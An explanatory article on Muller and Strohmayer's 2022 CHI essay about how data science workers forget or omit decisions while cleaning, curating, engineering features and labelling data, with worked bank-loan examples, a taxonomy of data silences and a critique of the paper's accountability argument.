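# "Forgetting Practices in the Data Sciences" by Michael Muller and Angelika Strohmayer (CHI 2022)

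## The studies of data work and labelling behind the paper, 2016 to 2021

*Forgetting Practices in the Data Sciences* (2022) is an essay by Michael Muller and Angelika Strohmayer about what people lose, hide or never write down while they prepare data for machine learning. It appeared in the proceedings of CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. Muller, then at IBM Research, had spent years interviewing and surveying data science workers. Strohmayer, at Northumbria University, had done research with people for whom being visible is a risk. They include sex workers, who warn one another about dangerous clients and have to keep those warnings unreadable to outsiders, including some legal authorities. The essay is a conceptual analysis with no new interviews or measurements, so its argument relies on earlier studies, several of them Muller's own.

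### A small example of data work

Data work is everything people do to data before they train a model on them, including choosing, cleaning and labelling them. For example, a bank that wants a model to predict which loan applicants are likely to repay might start from three old applications.

| Record | Age | Weeks lived | Weeks employed | Share of weeks employed | Good risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
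| A | 50 | 2,600 | 1,300 | 0.50 | yes |
| B | 25 | 1,300 | 260 | 0.20 | no |
| C | 40 | 2,080 | 780* | 0.38 | yes |

Each row is a record of one applicant, and each column is a variable. Applicant C left the employment question blank, so somebody at the bank filled in 780, the average of the other two answers. Replacing a missing value with an estimate is called imputation, and the asterisk marks the imputed value. Without the asterisk, the next person to open the table could not tell the estimate from the two real answers.

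The applicants didn't supply the fifth column. A worker computed it by dividing weeks employed by weeks lived. Making new variables from existing ones for a model to use is called feature engineering. Muller and Strohmayer use the same ratio to show how much judgement simple arithmetic can involve. The choice of denominator matters most for young applicants. If the worker counts only the weeks since each applicant's eighteenth birthday, A scores 0.78, B scores 0.71 and C scores 0.68, so B moves from a distant last place to second. Neither version is a mistake, but leaving out the school years assumes that nobody holds a job while at school. Muller and Strohmayer describe this as an upper-class assumption, and a person who sees only the finished column can't tell that anyone made it.

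The last column holds the labels. A label is the value a person assigns to a record as the answer the model should learn to predict. Here, a loan officer read each application and wrote yes or no. Once people treat the whole set of labels as correct for training or testing a model, it is called the ground truth. The model's score measures how closely its predictions match the loan officer's decisions, so if the officer was careless or prejudiced, a high score only means that the predictions reproduce the officer's mistakes or prejudice.

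### How people shape data and labels

Scholars had been criticizing the idea of "raw" data for some time before Muller's studies. In 2016 the artist Mimi Onuoha made *The Library of Missing Datasets*, about the gaps in otherwise plentiful data, and Muller and Strohmayer later used it as their starting point for classifying kinds of silence. In 2017 the researcher Melanie Feinberg described data as a material that people design with, and Samir Passi and Steven Jackson argued that a focus on rules hides the work of making an algorithm run on actual data.

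Accounts of data science itself still focused mostly on pipelines and workflows, with little on how people handle the data. In 2019, Muller and seven colleagues addressed that gap in *How Data Science Workers Work with Data*, which draws on interviews with 21 data science professionals. They identified five points on a scale of how far the worker intervenes: discovery, capture, curation, design and creation.

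At the discovery end, the worker finds data that somebody else has collected and takes them as given. Capture involves deciding what to collect, and teams may revise that decision. Muller and Strohmayer mention some that went from surveys to videos to mobile phone records as the needs of a project changed. Curation, as they use the word, means selecting within a dataset, for example by throwing out records with extreme values. Feature engineering belongs under design because the worker makes a variable to suit the model. Labelling belongs under creation because the values in the label column did not exist until somebody wrote them.

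Even discovery takes judgement, since a person has to recognise a dataset as relevant before it becomes "the data" for a project. The interviews mostly add a vocabulary to the older arguments about raw data. It has proved useful to later researchers, such as Windl and colleagues (2022), who related the ways design teams work on AI products to the same five interventions. Twenty-one interviews cannot establish how often each kind of intervention happens or how much it changes a model's output, but they did show that workers develop an intuitive sense of their data and act on it. This helps the work but makes it harder for others to follow later, because workers seldom write down what they did by intuition.

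By 2020, researchers were asking who decides the labels in a dataset. Much of the earlier research on bad labels had blamed individual annotators, the people hired to label images or text, for letting their own opinions affect their work. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) describes three commercial projects in which annotators labelled data for computer vision. It found that people higher in the hierarchy imposed interpretations on the annotators, following what clients and the market demanded. On this account, a label may reflect the client's categories more than the annotator's judgement, and training annotators better would not change that.

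*Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (Muller, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) studies labelling by teams that include domain experts, whose professional knowledge the labels depend on. Most earlier research had concerned crowdworkers, who label records piecemeal through online platforms. The 2021 study describes qualitatively how expert labellers experience the work, how their teams organise themselves and where quality problems arise. Its main result is a set of three patterns in how teams design ground truth. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists decide what a model should predict, summarises these patterns.

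In principled design, the team works from the top down, writing its labelling guidelines before anyone labels a record. At the bank, a committee would define "good risk" and the loan officers would apply the definition. Iterative design works from the bottom up, and the team can refine the rules as it labels. The officers might label fifty applications, notice that seasonal workers fit neither answer, and amend the definition before going on. Improvisational design is open-ended, and both the labels and the way of assigning them can change suddenly and without a plan. The officers might finish all the applications and then learn that the bank wants three grades of risk instead of two.

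That last situation is plausible, since Muller and colleagues found that clients sometimes imposed new requirements after a team had produced a complete set of labels, and the finished ground truth had to change to suit them. This is consistent with the findings from the commercial annotation projects, and the agreement carries some weight because the two studies looked at quite different workers. Even expert labelling teams seem to remain subject to the demands of the people paying for the labels.

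The three patterns are not a ranking from good practice to bad. Experts often learn what a category means only by applying it, and a team that refuses to revise its guidelines may end up with labels that are consistent but useless. But after a revision, unless the officers go back over the first fifty applications, those labels follow the old definition and the rest follow the new one, and a "yes" looks the same in either case. Someone reading the column also can't tell whether its definition came from months of planning or from a phone call the day before delivery.

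In a sentence from the 2021 study that Muller and Strohmayer quote, ground truth begins to look less like objective truth and more like "a worthwhile social accomplishment". The word "worthwhile" matters because the study did not set out to debunk ground truth. *Position* (2026), whose full title goes on to call every ground truth a human construction, cites the study for the point that experts and developers have to negotiate what they are labelling.

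### Why data work goes unrewarded

In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) found that employers tended to undervalue the people whose judgement data depend on. The team, at Google Research, interviewed 53 AI practitioners between May and July 2020: 23 in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West African countries. All were building systems whose errors could hurt living beings, in areas such as cancer diagnosis, loans, road safety and poaching prevention. The title quotes an interviewee who worked on healthcare in India.

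The study's central idea is the data cascade, a chain of harmful effects that starts with a problem in the data and compounds as the project goes on. Of the practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45.3% reported two or more in a given project. Developers trained models for detecting eye disease on clean images, for instance, and even specks of dust made the models fail in use. Some cascades took two or three years to surface, partly because practitioners mostly checked the accuracy of the whole system and had no comparable measure for the dataset. A model can fit its data well even when the data leave out something important. One team in India predicted where poachers would strike, and learned that its data were missing most of the poaching attacks only when wildlife patrollers disputed the predictions.

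The 92% is the share of interviewees who described such an experience, not an estimate of how many AI projects fail. The researchers counted it from interview transcripts, and they recruited partly through personal contacts and referrals. They held the interviews by video during the pandemic, so they heard about the work without watching it. The figure is still good evidence that the problem is common among people who are well aware that data quality matters.

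Cascades most often began with changes in the physical world, which 54.7% of interviewees reported. For example, wind might move a traffic camera slightly, and a model would stop recognising violations. The second most common cause, at 43.4%, was developers making decisions about data, including labels, without the necessary knowledge. An interviewee in credit assessment estimated that 10 to 15% of insurers' past rulings on claims, which served as the ground truth, were wrong, and saw no way to correct them.

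People who knew all this still neglected the data, which Sambasivan and colleagues attribute mainly to incentives, funding and training. Work on models brought publications, citations and jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track and so hard to reward. Clients and funders were reluctant to pay for careful collection and labelling but expected "magic", so some practitioners tuned their models to perform well in demonstrations. University courses used small, tidy practice datasets and rarely taught students to collect or document real ones. The people gathering data in the field often had the weakest incentives. A startup founder recalled a community health worker in India who had collected good data but lost heart because the salary stayed at 3,000 rupees a month regardless of the data's quality.

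These incentives also affect record-keeping. About a fifth of the interviewees (20.8%) traced a cascade to poor documentation between organisations. This was the least common of the four origins the study counted, though people tend to discover missing records by chance. One robotics team in the United States lost four months of medical data because descriptions of the data were missing and collaborators had changed the format without understanding the context. An aquaculture team, by contrast, had kept such thorough field notes, down to the time of a lunch break, that it could later diagnose a fault and save a large dataset that would have been very hard to collect again.

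Sambasivan and colleagues noticed that their 53 interviewees tended to see data as "operations", whereas the workers in Muller's 2019 study approached it with something like a craftsman's care. The samples may fully explain the difference, since Muller studied data science professionals, while Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed startup founders, engineers and academics racing to get systems into use. Both findings can also be true of the same person, who adjusts data skilfully but has little reason to write the adjustments down because the organisation rewards only the model. Muller and Strohmayer started from the idea that people shape data at every step, and asked what happens to the knowledge of how they did it.

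## The kinds of forgetting the paper distinguishes

Muller and Strohmayer begin by arguing that forgetting can help people who work with data. Leaving out details lets them concentrate on one problem at a time, or build a simpler and more general idea from messy particulars. Forgetting becomes harmful when people forget that they left anything out, because they then lack the information they need to explain why a model's results are biased or odd.

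Programmers often rely on the helpful kind of forgetting. Someone who calls a function that a colleague wrote can ignore how it works, and can usually open the source code if something goes wrong. Muller and Strohmayer call this reversible forgetting, and argue that data science workers often can't recover what has been forgotten. If a worker deletes the asterisk beside the imputed value in the bank's table, for example, nobody can restore it from the table alone.

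Muller and Strohmayer call the practice of dropping information, intentionally or not, "forgettance", the counterpart of remembrance. The word comes from a conference paper on artificial general intelligence, in which Thórisson and colleagues used it for removing the least relevant knowledge.

### Where the categories come from

Muller and Strohmayer draw on Geoffrey Bowker's book *Memory Practices in the Sciences* (2005) for the idea that forgetting is part of remembering. Bowker observed that an archive works by keeping certain facts and consistently leaving out others.

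Muller and Strohmayer take five of their types of forgetting from *Seven types of forgetting*, a 2008 essay by the social anthropologist Paul Connerton, who argued that forgetting is sometimes a good thing. The five are annulment, prescriptive forgetting, repressive erasure, humiliated silence and structural amnesia. Muller and Strohmayer leave out the forgetting that helps a person form a new identity, and planned obsolescence, in which markets depend on people discarding things quickly.

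Muller and Strohmayer adapt their umbrella term, "data silence", from Mimi Onuoha. In *The Library of Missing Datasets* (2016), Onuoha defined "missing data sets" as "blank spots that exist in spaces that are otherwise data-saturated", and added that the word "missing" implies that something should exist but does not. Muller and Strohmayer give "data silence" the same definition, but the phrase does not imply that the data should exist, so it can also cover information that nobody misses, such as an irrelevant column that a worker deletes.

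### The types in Table 1

The paper's Table 1 has fourteen rows in three groups. The first row defines data silence in general, and the other thirteen are types.

| Group | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Modest Silences | Data silence | A blank spot among otherwise plentiful data |
| | Syntactic silence | A few records that a system cannot read, which may all come from one overlooked group |
| | Inferential silence | A conclusion based on one isolated or hand-picked factor |
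| | Substitution | A trace or proxy standing in for the event or person |
| | WYSIATI ("what you see is all there is") | Assuming that the easily available data are all anyone needs |
| | Annulment | Dropping what is unimportant or distracting |
| Silence as Force | Prescriptive forgetting | An alleged consensus that some things are best forgotten |
| | Repressive erasure | Destroying records to benefit the powerful |
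| | Humiliated silence | Pressure not to mention what society treats as shameful |
| | Colonial unknowing | Suppressing knowledge of colonised peoples or of crimes against them |
| Ambivalent Silences | Structural amnesia | A person, institution or state controlling how others will remember it |
| | Redacted data | Hiding or removing data to protect vulnerable people |
| | Covert silence | Altering data, usually about others, so that the change is hard to detect |
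| | Selectively legible data | Data that different groups read differently |

Modest Silences are mostly harmless and not ill-intentioned. Silence as Force is more deliberate and puts others at a disadvantage. Ambivalent Silences have mixed or uncertain motives. Muller and Strohmayer avoided a plain division into good and bad because they distrusted binary categories as too simple and too likely to serve people in power. In *haiku for data work*, a page of short poems with notes, Muller credits the book *Data Feminism* with teaching them this distrust.

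### Modest Silences: the records that fail to parse

The main example of a syntactic silence comes from business analytics. In *Data Silence*, a blog post by Jim Harris, the data specialist Bradley Fordham warns about the few records in a large dataset that software cannot parse, or convert into meaningful values. Analysts tend to ignore these records because there are so few. But records often fail to parse for similar reasons, so even 0.1% of a population may be a coherent group.

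The 0.1% figure is hypothetical, but such a group could escape notice. Suppose the bank has a million old applications, 90% of them from good risks. Its software rejects 1,000 because the name field accepts only basic Latin letters, and half of those were from good risks. Dropping them raises the share of good risks from 90% to about 90.04%, a change nobody would notice. But if only 1,250 applicants had names with other characters, the model now has just 250 of them to learn from.

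Muller and Strohmayer point to real restrictions like this one, including name fields that cannot hold some Indigenous names and databases that allow only two genders. "Modest" describes the intention behind a syntactic silence better than its effects, since a government that fails to count people may also fail to fund or care for them. Muller and Strohmayer write that Indigenous Nations in North America have begun their own tally of missing and murdered women and girls because most non-Indigenous police departments keep no such statistics.

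Fordham's examples of other silences are about car sales. If 41% of the cars sold in a quarter were blue, an analyst might infer that customers like blue. But if 70% of those blue cars were the previous year's model, dealers had probably discounted them. The analyst's mistake is an inferential silence. Sales records also cover only the cars that manufacturers built, so an analyst cannot learn from them what customers wanted but could not buy. Harris links that gap to WYSIATI ("what you see is all there is"), a term from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

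### Silence as Force: the residential schools

In Canada, the United States and other former British colonies, authorities took Indigenous children from their parents and sent them to boarding schools, where staff punished them for speaking their own languages. Muller and Strohmayer use these "residential schools" as their example of colonial unknowing, because the knowledge was never lost. Survivors and their nations had it, as did the religious organisations that ran most of the schools, though these organisations' records were sealed or overseas when the paper appeared. Many non-Indigenous people first learned what had happened in 2021, even though books and official reports had already described it.

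Muller and Strohmayer compare this to *damnatio memoriae*, a Roman ruler's attempt to wipe out the memory of a predecessor. In both cases, someone who knows something tries to stop others from knowing it. For example, some religious institutions removed grave markers, and some local governments paved over graves.

Muller and Strohmayer write that ground-penetrating radar had revealed the graves of nearly 10,000 children at North American schools, but this number lacks support. For the radar work they cite only a 2020 book chapter, published before the survey in Kamloops, British Columbia, that prompted a wave of searches in 2021. Radar detects disturbances in the ground and cannot by itself confirm a burial. Azizi Kashi (2026) reports in *Unearthing the truth about residential schools* that the Kamloops survey found 215 "anomalies", or potential unmarked graves. Scott Hamilton, an archaeologist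 with a survivor-led organisation in Ontario, criticises other search teams for expecting such technology to solve the problem.

Written records are firmer evidence of the deaths. *Manitoba to protect burial site near former residential school* (McDowell, 2026) reports that more than 50 children who attended residential school are buried on the site of a campground near the former school in Brandon. The province now plans to acquire the site. *Kinew sits with First Nations leaders to honour children at school* (Hobson, 2026) mentions church records and newspaper articles that recorded deaths among the Brandon pupils. *Documents Shed Light on Deaths at an Alberta Residential School* (Hermiston, 2026) describes records of years of disease and student deaths at the Sturgeon Lake school, where the search for unmarked graves continues. Brandon fits the idea of colonial unknowing well even without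 the figure of 10,000, because the burial ground became a campground even though people had written the deaths down.

### Ambivalent Silences: the burned papers

After the Taliban took over Afghanistan in August 2021, a former translator burned the documents that showed he had worked for the United States. Muller and Strohmayer take the case from a press report, which gives his name as Muhibullar. Militia members were reportedly going door to door looking for people like him, and the documents would have identified him as a target. Burning them made him safer at home, but it also destroyed what may have been his only proof of his work for the United States, which would have supported his case for a visa to leave the country.

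Muller and Strohmayer class this as redacted data, along with the case of an Afghan woman who hid or burned the school certificates she had been proud of. A hidden certificate, unlike a burned one, can be recovered if the danger passes, so the distinction between reversible and irreversible forgetting matters here too.

The translator needed selectively legible data, in this case a document that a visa officer could read but a militia could not. Muller and Strohmayer's main example of such data is the song "Follow the Drinking Gourd", which they describe as a map in words that guided enslaved people north to freedom while sounding harmless to enslavers. They cite a 1967 lecture by Martin Luther King Jr. and a 2020 essay as evidence. Both date from more than a century after slavery ended in the United States, so the escape-map story remains their claim rather than established history.

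The coded warnings that sex workers share about dangerous clients also fit the category, so it does not depend on the song. The US census fits too. Muller and Strohmayer write that a barrier between census data and law enforcement has historically let people take part safely even if they needed to stay unknown to the authorities.

### Intention as the dividing line

Table 2 in the paper offers a simpler vocabulary with three columns. These are four of its six rows, with explanations added.

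| | Remembrance | Forgettance | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Rememberer | Forgetter | Obliviator or unknower |
| Object | Memory | *Oubli*, a thing forgotten | *Damnatio memoriae*, a thing someone wants others to forget |
| Assistance | Aids to memory | Engines of forgetting | Forces of unknowing |
| Stakeholders | Beneficiaries | Beneficiaries | Beneficiaries and "maleficiaries", the people harmed |

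Remembrance means recording and organising what a community wants to keep, typically with the help of databases. Forgettance means dropping information so that people can focus on what matters. Erasure means hiding information that somebody else may want to know. Muller and Strohmayer write that forgettance and erasure differ mainly in intention, since the data can look the same in either case. A bank worker might delete the 1,000 unreadable applications because they keep crashing the software, or because a manager wants to conceal how the bank treats those applicants. Erasure can also have a good purpose, as it did for the translator.

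The table's stakeholders row lists only beneficiaries for forgettance, under which Muller and Strohmayer include syntactic silences. But the applicants whose records failed to parse may be worse off even if nobody wished them harm. The table has no place for harm that well-meaning people cause by accident, although the paper is largely about it.

### The 2024 revision

Muller's *Data Silences* (2024) is a four-page paper that won a best paper award. In *Configurations of Data Science Teams*, a web page about this research, Muller describes the paper as a revision of the 2022 taxonomy. The revised version has fifteen types in four groups, up from thirteen in three. In the paper, Muller also calls for better record-keeping in data tools.

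| 2024 group | Types kept, with their 2022 group | Types added |
|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent | Substitution, inferential silence, annulment, WYSIATI (all modest) | None |
| Care | Redacted data, selective legibility, structural amnesia (all ambivalent) | Boundary object |
| Repressive | Syntactic silence (modest); prescriptive forgetting, humiliated silence (both force) | Epistemic injustice, panoptic silence |
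| Obliviating | Colonial unknowing (force) | Data unknowing |

A boundary object is something that different parties interpret differently. In 2022, this idea was part of the definition of selectively legible data. Epistemic injustice is a refusal to acknowledge other people's perspectives, and panoptic silence is the effect of constant surveillance on speech. Data unknowing is the systematic but unintended hiding of uncertainties in data work. Repressive erasure and covert silence are no longer separate types, and there is no longer an ambivalent group.

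These changes suggest the categories are loose. A database with only two options for gender could reflect a deliberate refusal to recognise anyone else, or a default that nobody thought about. Such a syntactic silence counts as innocent in the 2022 grouping and as repressive in the 2024 grouping, though the database field is the same. Moving redaction to "care" also leaves out a case Muller and Strohmayer had recognised, in which somebody removes knowledge of other people to harm them.

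Some of Connerton's types had changed meaning by 2022. In the interview *Historical Amnesias* (Kastner, Najafi and Connerton, 2011), Connerton gives prescriptive forgetting as an example of forgetting that can do good. For example, the treaty of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, required the former enemies to forget the damage as well as forgive it. Muller and Strohmayer reasonably ask who belongs to the supposed consensus, and they list prescriptive forgetting under force. Muller's 2024 paper places it among the repressive silences.

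The meaning of structural amnesia has changed even more. For Connerton it meant that people remember only the socially important links in their ancestry, so a society organised around fathers forgets its mothers' lines. In 2022 it meant managing one's image, and in 2024 it meant deleting data to protect people from harmful labels. Muller and Strohmayer's example of a person asserting a new gender identity is close to Connerton's type about forming a new identity, which they left out. But they called their table "inevitably incomplete" and invited others to extend it. The types work better as prompts for noticing what a dataset lacks than as a classification that two people would apply the same way.

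### Whether one vocabulary blurs responsibility

Using one word for deleted outliers and hidden graves reminds data workers that a routine deletion can remove a whole group of people, and that institutions can do this without anyone intending harm. But it can also make a careless analyst sound like a perpetrator, or a crime sound like an oversight. The 2024 paper runs this risk by putting data unknowing, which it describes as unintended, in the same group as colonial unknowing. It defines that group as silences used to deny the existence of data, and sometimes of people.

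Muller and Strohmayer argue that context and intention decide how to judge each case. This works for the residential schools, where sealed records and removed grave markers are evidence of what the institutions knew. It works less well for ordinary data work, because people often don't record why they deleted something. An investigator who finds 1,000 applications missing may have no way to learn why.

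One way round this is to describe the loss before judging the motive. Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Undone*, a short paper that cites both of Muller's, separate four terms:

- *Erasure* is an operation that removes data or disables access to them, whatever the reason.
- *Unlearning* is a deliberate technical attempt to remove or limit the influence of particular data on a trained model.
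- *Exclusion* is an earlier decision not to collect, label or include something.
- *Forgetting* is the umbrella term for the ways in which something becomes unavailable.

If an applicant asks the bank to delete a record, deleting the row is erasure. A model already trained on that row is still influenced by it, and removing that influence would take unlearning. If the bank decided never to collect an applicant's details, that is exclusion. In Muller and Strohmayer's paper, "erasure" implies a wish to hide something, so the two papers use the word differently.

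Makovska and colleagues also note that forgetting varies in whether anyone intended it, how long it lasts, whether people can reverse it and how many records it affects. An investigator can often determine the last three without knowing anyone's motives. In a reply to Connerton, *Should we forget forgetting?*, the psychologists Singer and Conway (2008) had similarly proposed treating forgetting as a matter of how accessible a memory is within a larger store. For example, sealed church records still exist but are hard to reach, unlike a burned certificate, which is gone.

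Jungs de Almeida, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024), in *Missing Data*, ask instead who is demanding information from whom. In 2021, 11 of Brazil's 26 states either did not collect or did not share data on the race of people killed by police. *Missing Data* doesn't establish which states failed to collect the data and which failed to share it, but a state owes the public an answer either way. The question is also useful for the Afghan translator, who faced one demand from a militia and another from a visa office. It is less useful for the bank's 1,000 applicants, who cannot demand their records back if they never learn that the software rejected them.

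## How each step of data preparation hides the one before

When a model treats a group of people unfairly, researchers often look for the cause in the dataset, which may leave the group out or contain years of unfair decisions. Muller and Strohmayer call this extrinsic bias, meaning bias that was in the data before anyone prepared it. Intrinsic bias is what people add while they prepare the data. If a bank turned down applicants from one neighbourhood for decades, its old loan decisions contain extrinsic bias. If an analyst then fills in missing incomes in a way that misrepresents that neighbourhood, the estimates add intrinsic bias.

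Muller and Strohmayer argue that researchers have paid less attention to intrinsic bias, and assume that the people who cause it mostly mean well. The changes workers make to data are necessary and usually look like common sense, so few workers check them for unfairness. They also have few tools for recording what they changed, and even fewer for recording why.

The same error can be intrinsic or extrinsic bias, depending on who receives the data. The analyst's bad estimates are intrinsic bias for the bank but extrinsic bias for a company that buys the finished file, and the buyer may have no way to learn that anyone added them.

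### Planning and choosing the data

Muller and Strohmayer draw data work as a "forgettance stack", in which each step is a layer that partly covers the one beneath it. At every layer, workers make the data more useful but lose sight of decisions made lower down. The fixed order is a simplification, since real teams often go back and repeat steps.

The bottom layer is the measurement plan, which sets out what the team wants to know and what will count as data. Somebody has to translate a practical problem into a business problem, and then into something a model can predict. A bank that is losing money on loans might decide to predict which applicants will default, and define default as three missed payments within two years. Plans tend to record conclusions like this one without the reasons, so the next worker can't tell whether the number three came from research, a regulation or a quick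 guess.

The next step is choosing the data. If the plan calls for tax records but those are expensive, a worker may instead use the incomes applicants stated on their forms. Muller and Strohmayer note that people who depart from a plan rarely write down how or why. An outdated plan can mislead a later reader more than a missing one, because it describes data the project never used.

### Cleaning and curating the loan records

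Cleaning means correcting errors, merging duplicate records and filling gaps. A paper on the cleaning tool MLClean describes how to replace an extreme entry with "a reasonable value". Muller and Strohmayer criticise it for not specifying who decides what is reasonable. If nobody records who cleaned the data, later workers can't know whose judgement they are relying on.

The worker who then curates the data, for instance by removing outliers, may not be the one who cleaned them. That worker may therefore treat real values and estimates as equally certain.

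In an invented example, a bank has 1,000 loan records, 100 of them from a group of applicants called B. Income is missing from 80 records, 40 of them in B, and an analyst fills each gap with the median income of all applicants. A second analyst then applies an outlier rule that removes 30 records with recorded incomes, 20 of them in B.

| Stage | Records | Records from B | Estimated incomes in B | Estimated incomes elsewhere |
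|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | none | none |
| After filling gaps | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40 of 900 (4.4%) |
| After removing outliers | 970 | 80 (8.2%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 40 of 890 (4.5%) |

The outlier rule removed a fifth of B's records and about 1% of everyone else's. This could happen if people in B tend to earn much less than other applicants, because more of their incomes would then count as extreme under a rule based on the whole file. The first analyst's estimates also affected which records the second analyst removed. Each estimate was set to the median, which is never an outlier, so the rule could remove only real incomes. B started with 60 real incomes and ended with 40, while all 40 estimates remained.

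Each analyst could defend their own step, but the next worker receives 970 complete records, and nothing in the file shows that 30 others existed or that half of B's incomes are estimates. Muller and Strohmayer warn that a rule based on income or home ownership could remove most of the disabled people or most of the people of colour from a dataset. They also note that researchers have done less to track the history of individual records than of whole datasets.

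### Engineering features and settling labels

Muller and Strohmayer call the original columns first-order predictors and the columns that workers compute from them second-order predictors. Errors in first-order predictors carry over into second-order ones. Suppose an applicant from B earns 20,000 a year but left the income question blank, and the analyst filled in the median of 40,000. If the applicant asked to borrow 10,000, a column for loan size divided by income will contain 0.25 instead of 0.5. The applicant now looks like a safer borrower than they are, and whoever computes the column can't know that it depends on an estimate.

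At the labelling layer, teams often collect several labels for each record to check quality. When the labellers disagree, teams commonly keep the most popular answer. For example, three loan officers might judge whether each applicant is a good risk. If all three say yes to one applicant and only two say yes to another, the bank stores "yes" for both.

One of those two labels may be much more reliable than the other. If each officer independently gives the right answer 80% of the time, a unanimous label is right about 98.5% of the time. A two-to-one label is right only 80% of the time, which is no better than asking one officer. Votes would split on 48% of records. A person who sees only the final column can't tell which labels were split, so the model trains on all of them as if they were equally certain.

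This calculation assumes that every applicant has a right label and that the officers make mistakes at random. Muller and Strohmayer are more concerned about disagreements that reflect different experience. The outvoted officer may be the only one who understands seasonal farm work, and may lose the vote on every farm worker in the file. They suggest that contested records might need more labellers. Extra labellers would help with random mistakes, but if they shared the majority's background, they would do little for the farm workers and could make the wrong label look more certain.

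### Training and deploying the model

By the time somebody trains a model, the team usually has one agreed file, which is easier to work with than several versions that partly contradict one another. Sambasivan and colleagues had already found that organisations reward model work more than data work. Muller and Strohmayer add that forgetting is convenient for the people who prepared the data, because their decisions get less scrutiny. They also write that workers at each step prefer not to know about the complications of the previous one. This is plausible, but the notebook studies they cite can't confirm it, because notes could equally be missing for lack of time.

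After training, a team typically packages the model and the preparation steps into a pipeline, software that takes in new data and returns predictions. Some companies keep their pipelines secret to protect intellectual property, even when the predictions affect bank loans, criminal justice or whom the police stop. Outsiders can then study the results but not the steps that produced them.

### How much data workers write down

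The paper's main evidence about record-keeping comes from studies of Jupyter notebooks, documents that can combine code, its results and explanatory text. Notebooks seem well suited to recording decisions because workers can explain each step beside the code. In *Exploration and Explanation in Computational Notebooks* (2018), Rule, Tabard and Hollan investigated whether people use them that way.

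They first analysed 1.23 million notebooks publicly available on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2017. More than a quarter (27.6%) contained no text, and the others had a median of 218 words. Notebooks consist of blocks called cells, which a worker can run in any order. Of the notebooks with saved results, 43.9% had cells that somebody had run out of order, so a reader who ran the code from top to bottom might get a different result.

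The GitHub collection included a lot of coursework, which may need less explanation than professional work. Rule and colleagues therefore also read 145 notebooks that accompanied academic publications, where authors have more reason to explain themselves. Of these, 77% had explanatory text besides headings. Within that group, 88% described the steps of the analysis but only 34% explained the reasoning, or about a quarter of all 145. Only 7 of the 52 projects they sampled discussed reasoning in the accompanying "readme" files.

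Half of the academic notebooks with comments in the code also contained traces of abandoned alternatives, because analysts had used comments to switch off one version of a step in favour of another. Rule and colleagues interviewed 15 academic analysts and heard that notebooks were often messy and personal, and that analysts had to clean them up before sharing. One said, "I wanted Jupyter to be the tool that tracked what I did", and was sad that it was not.

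Muller and Strohmayer also list questions that programmers wanted to answer about their own code and data, such as "What questions did I ask that didn't pan out?" Programmers also wanted to find out how they had cleaned the data from start to finish. Muller and Strohmayer credit these questions to *Exploring exploratory programming* (Kery and Myers, 2017), which offers a framework for describing work in which programmers experiment because they can't specify the result in advance. The questions don't show how often programmers fail to find the answers.

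These studies make a good case that analysts record steps more often than reasons. They are weaker evidence about commercial teams preparing data for deployed models, since Rule and colleagues examined public notebooks and interviewed academics. The figures are also from 2017, and software has since made explanatory text easier to produce. But text generated from the code afterwards would describe the steps rather than the reasons, which most notebooks lacked.

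### The argument about accountability

Muller and Strohmayer use the stack to argue that forgetting makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a model. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People make decisions at every layer that affect what the model learns.
2. They seldom record these decisions, and record their reasons even less often.
3. Nobody can inspect, contest or reverse a decision that left no record.
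4. The finished data therefore pass for objective facts, and critics can examine only the model's outcomes.

A regulator could still test the bank's model and find that it wrongly rejects applicants from B more often than others. But the regulator could not tell whether the cause was the estimated incomes, the outlier rule or the loan officers' labels. The bank would therefore not know whether to start by collecting the missing incomes, restoring the deleted records or asking other officers to review the labels.

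The fourth step also combines forgetting with secrecy. A bank that kept perfect records but refused to share them would look the same to the regulator as a bank that kept none. Better record-keeping would help a bank's own staff, but outsiders would still need a right to see the records.

### How much preparation choices change the result

The first premise is an empirical claim that could be true of some choices but not others. If the bank's model would treat B the same way however the analysts handled missing incomes, losing the record of that choice would do little harm.

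Researchers can test this with a multiverse analysis, which repeats a project many times with different defensible choices. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) adapts the method to fairness in machine learning. The team lists every relevant decision, builds a model for each combination of options, and measures each model's fairness and performance. If the bank had three ways to treat missing incomes, three outlier rules, two formulas for the employment ratio and two ways to settle split votes, it would compare 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 versions.

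Making the list can reveal decisions that people made without noticing. The comparison also guards against "fairness hacking", in which a team tries many versions and reports only the one that looks fairest. But a multiverse analysis covers only the options people think to include. If the bank's analysts take the recorded labels for granted, all 36 versions will contain the same prejudices.

Selective reporting is also a risk outside machine learning. Liu, Althoff and Heer (2019), in *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured*, examined nine published studies and interviewed their authors about the decisions behind them. They note that analysing data involves many decisions, some arbitrary, and that different choices can lead to different conclusions.

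*The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) provides more direct evidence about missing values. The way they were handled had a statistically significant effect on fairness in a sizeable number of the cases tested. Among those cases, deleting incomplete records gave the fairest results on average, while filling gaps with the most common value, or with values based on the most similar records, gave the least fair. The effect sometimes depended on the type of model, and in those cases deletion combined with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, did best.

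This supports the first premise for at least one routine choice, although the effect was not significant in every case. If the first analyst had instead deleted the 80 incomplete records and the second had removed the same 30 outliers, 890 records would remain, only 40 of them (4.5%) from B. The model would learn from real incomes, but B's share of the records would be less than half its original size. The study found that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy depended on the dataset, so the bank would have to test both options on its own data.

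### Whether the forgetting is irreversible

The third premise is the weakest. It relies on Muller and Strohmayer's contrast between forgetting in ordinary programming, which is reversible, and forgetting in data science, much of which they call non-reversible "in practical terms". The contrast has a sound basis, because a program usually can't run without its code, while a model can train on a file whose history is gone.

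But if the bank kept the original file and each record had a stable identification number, an analyst could compare that file with the final one and identify all 80 estimated incomes and all 30 deleted records. The preparation code would show how the first analyst had calculated the estimates and what rule they had used for outliers. A packaged pipeline often contains some of this code, so deployment can preserve a record of the steps inside a company while hiding them from everyone else.

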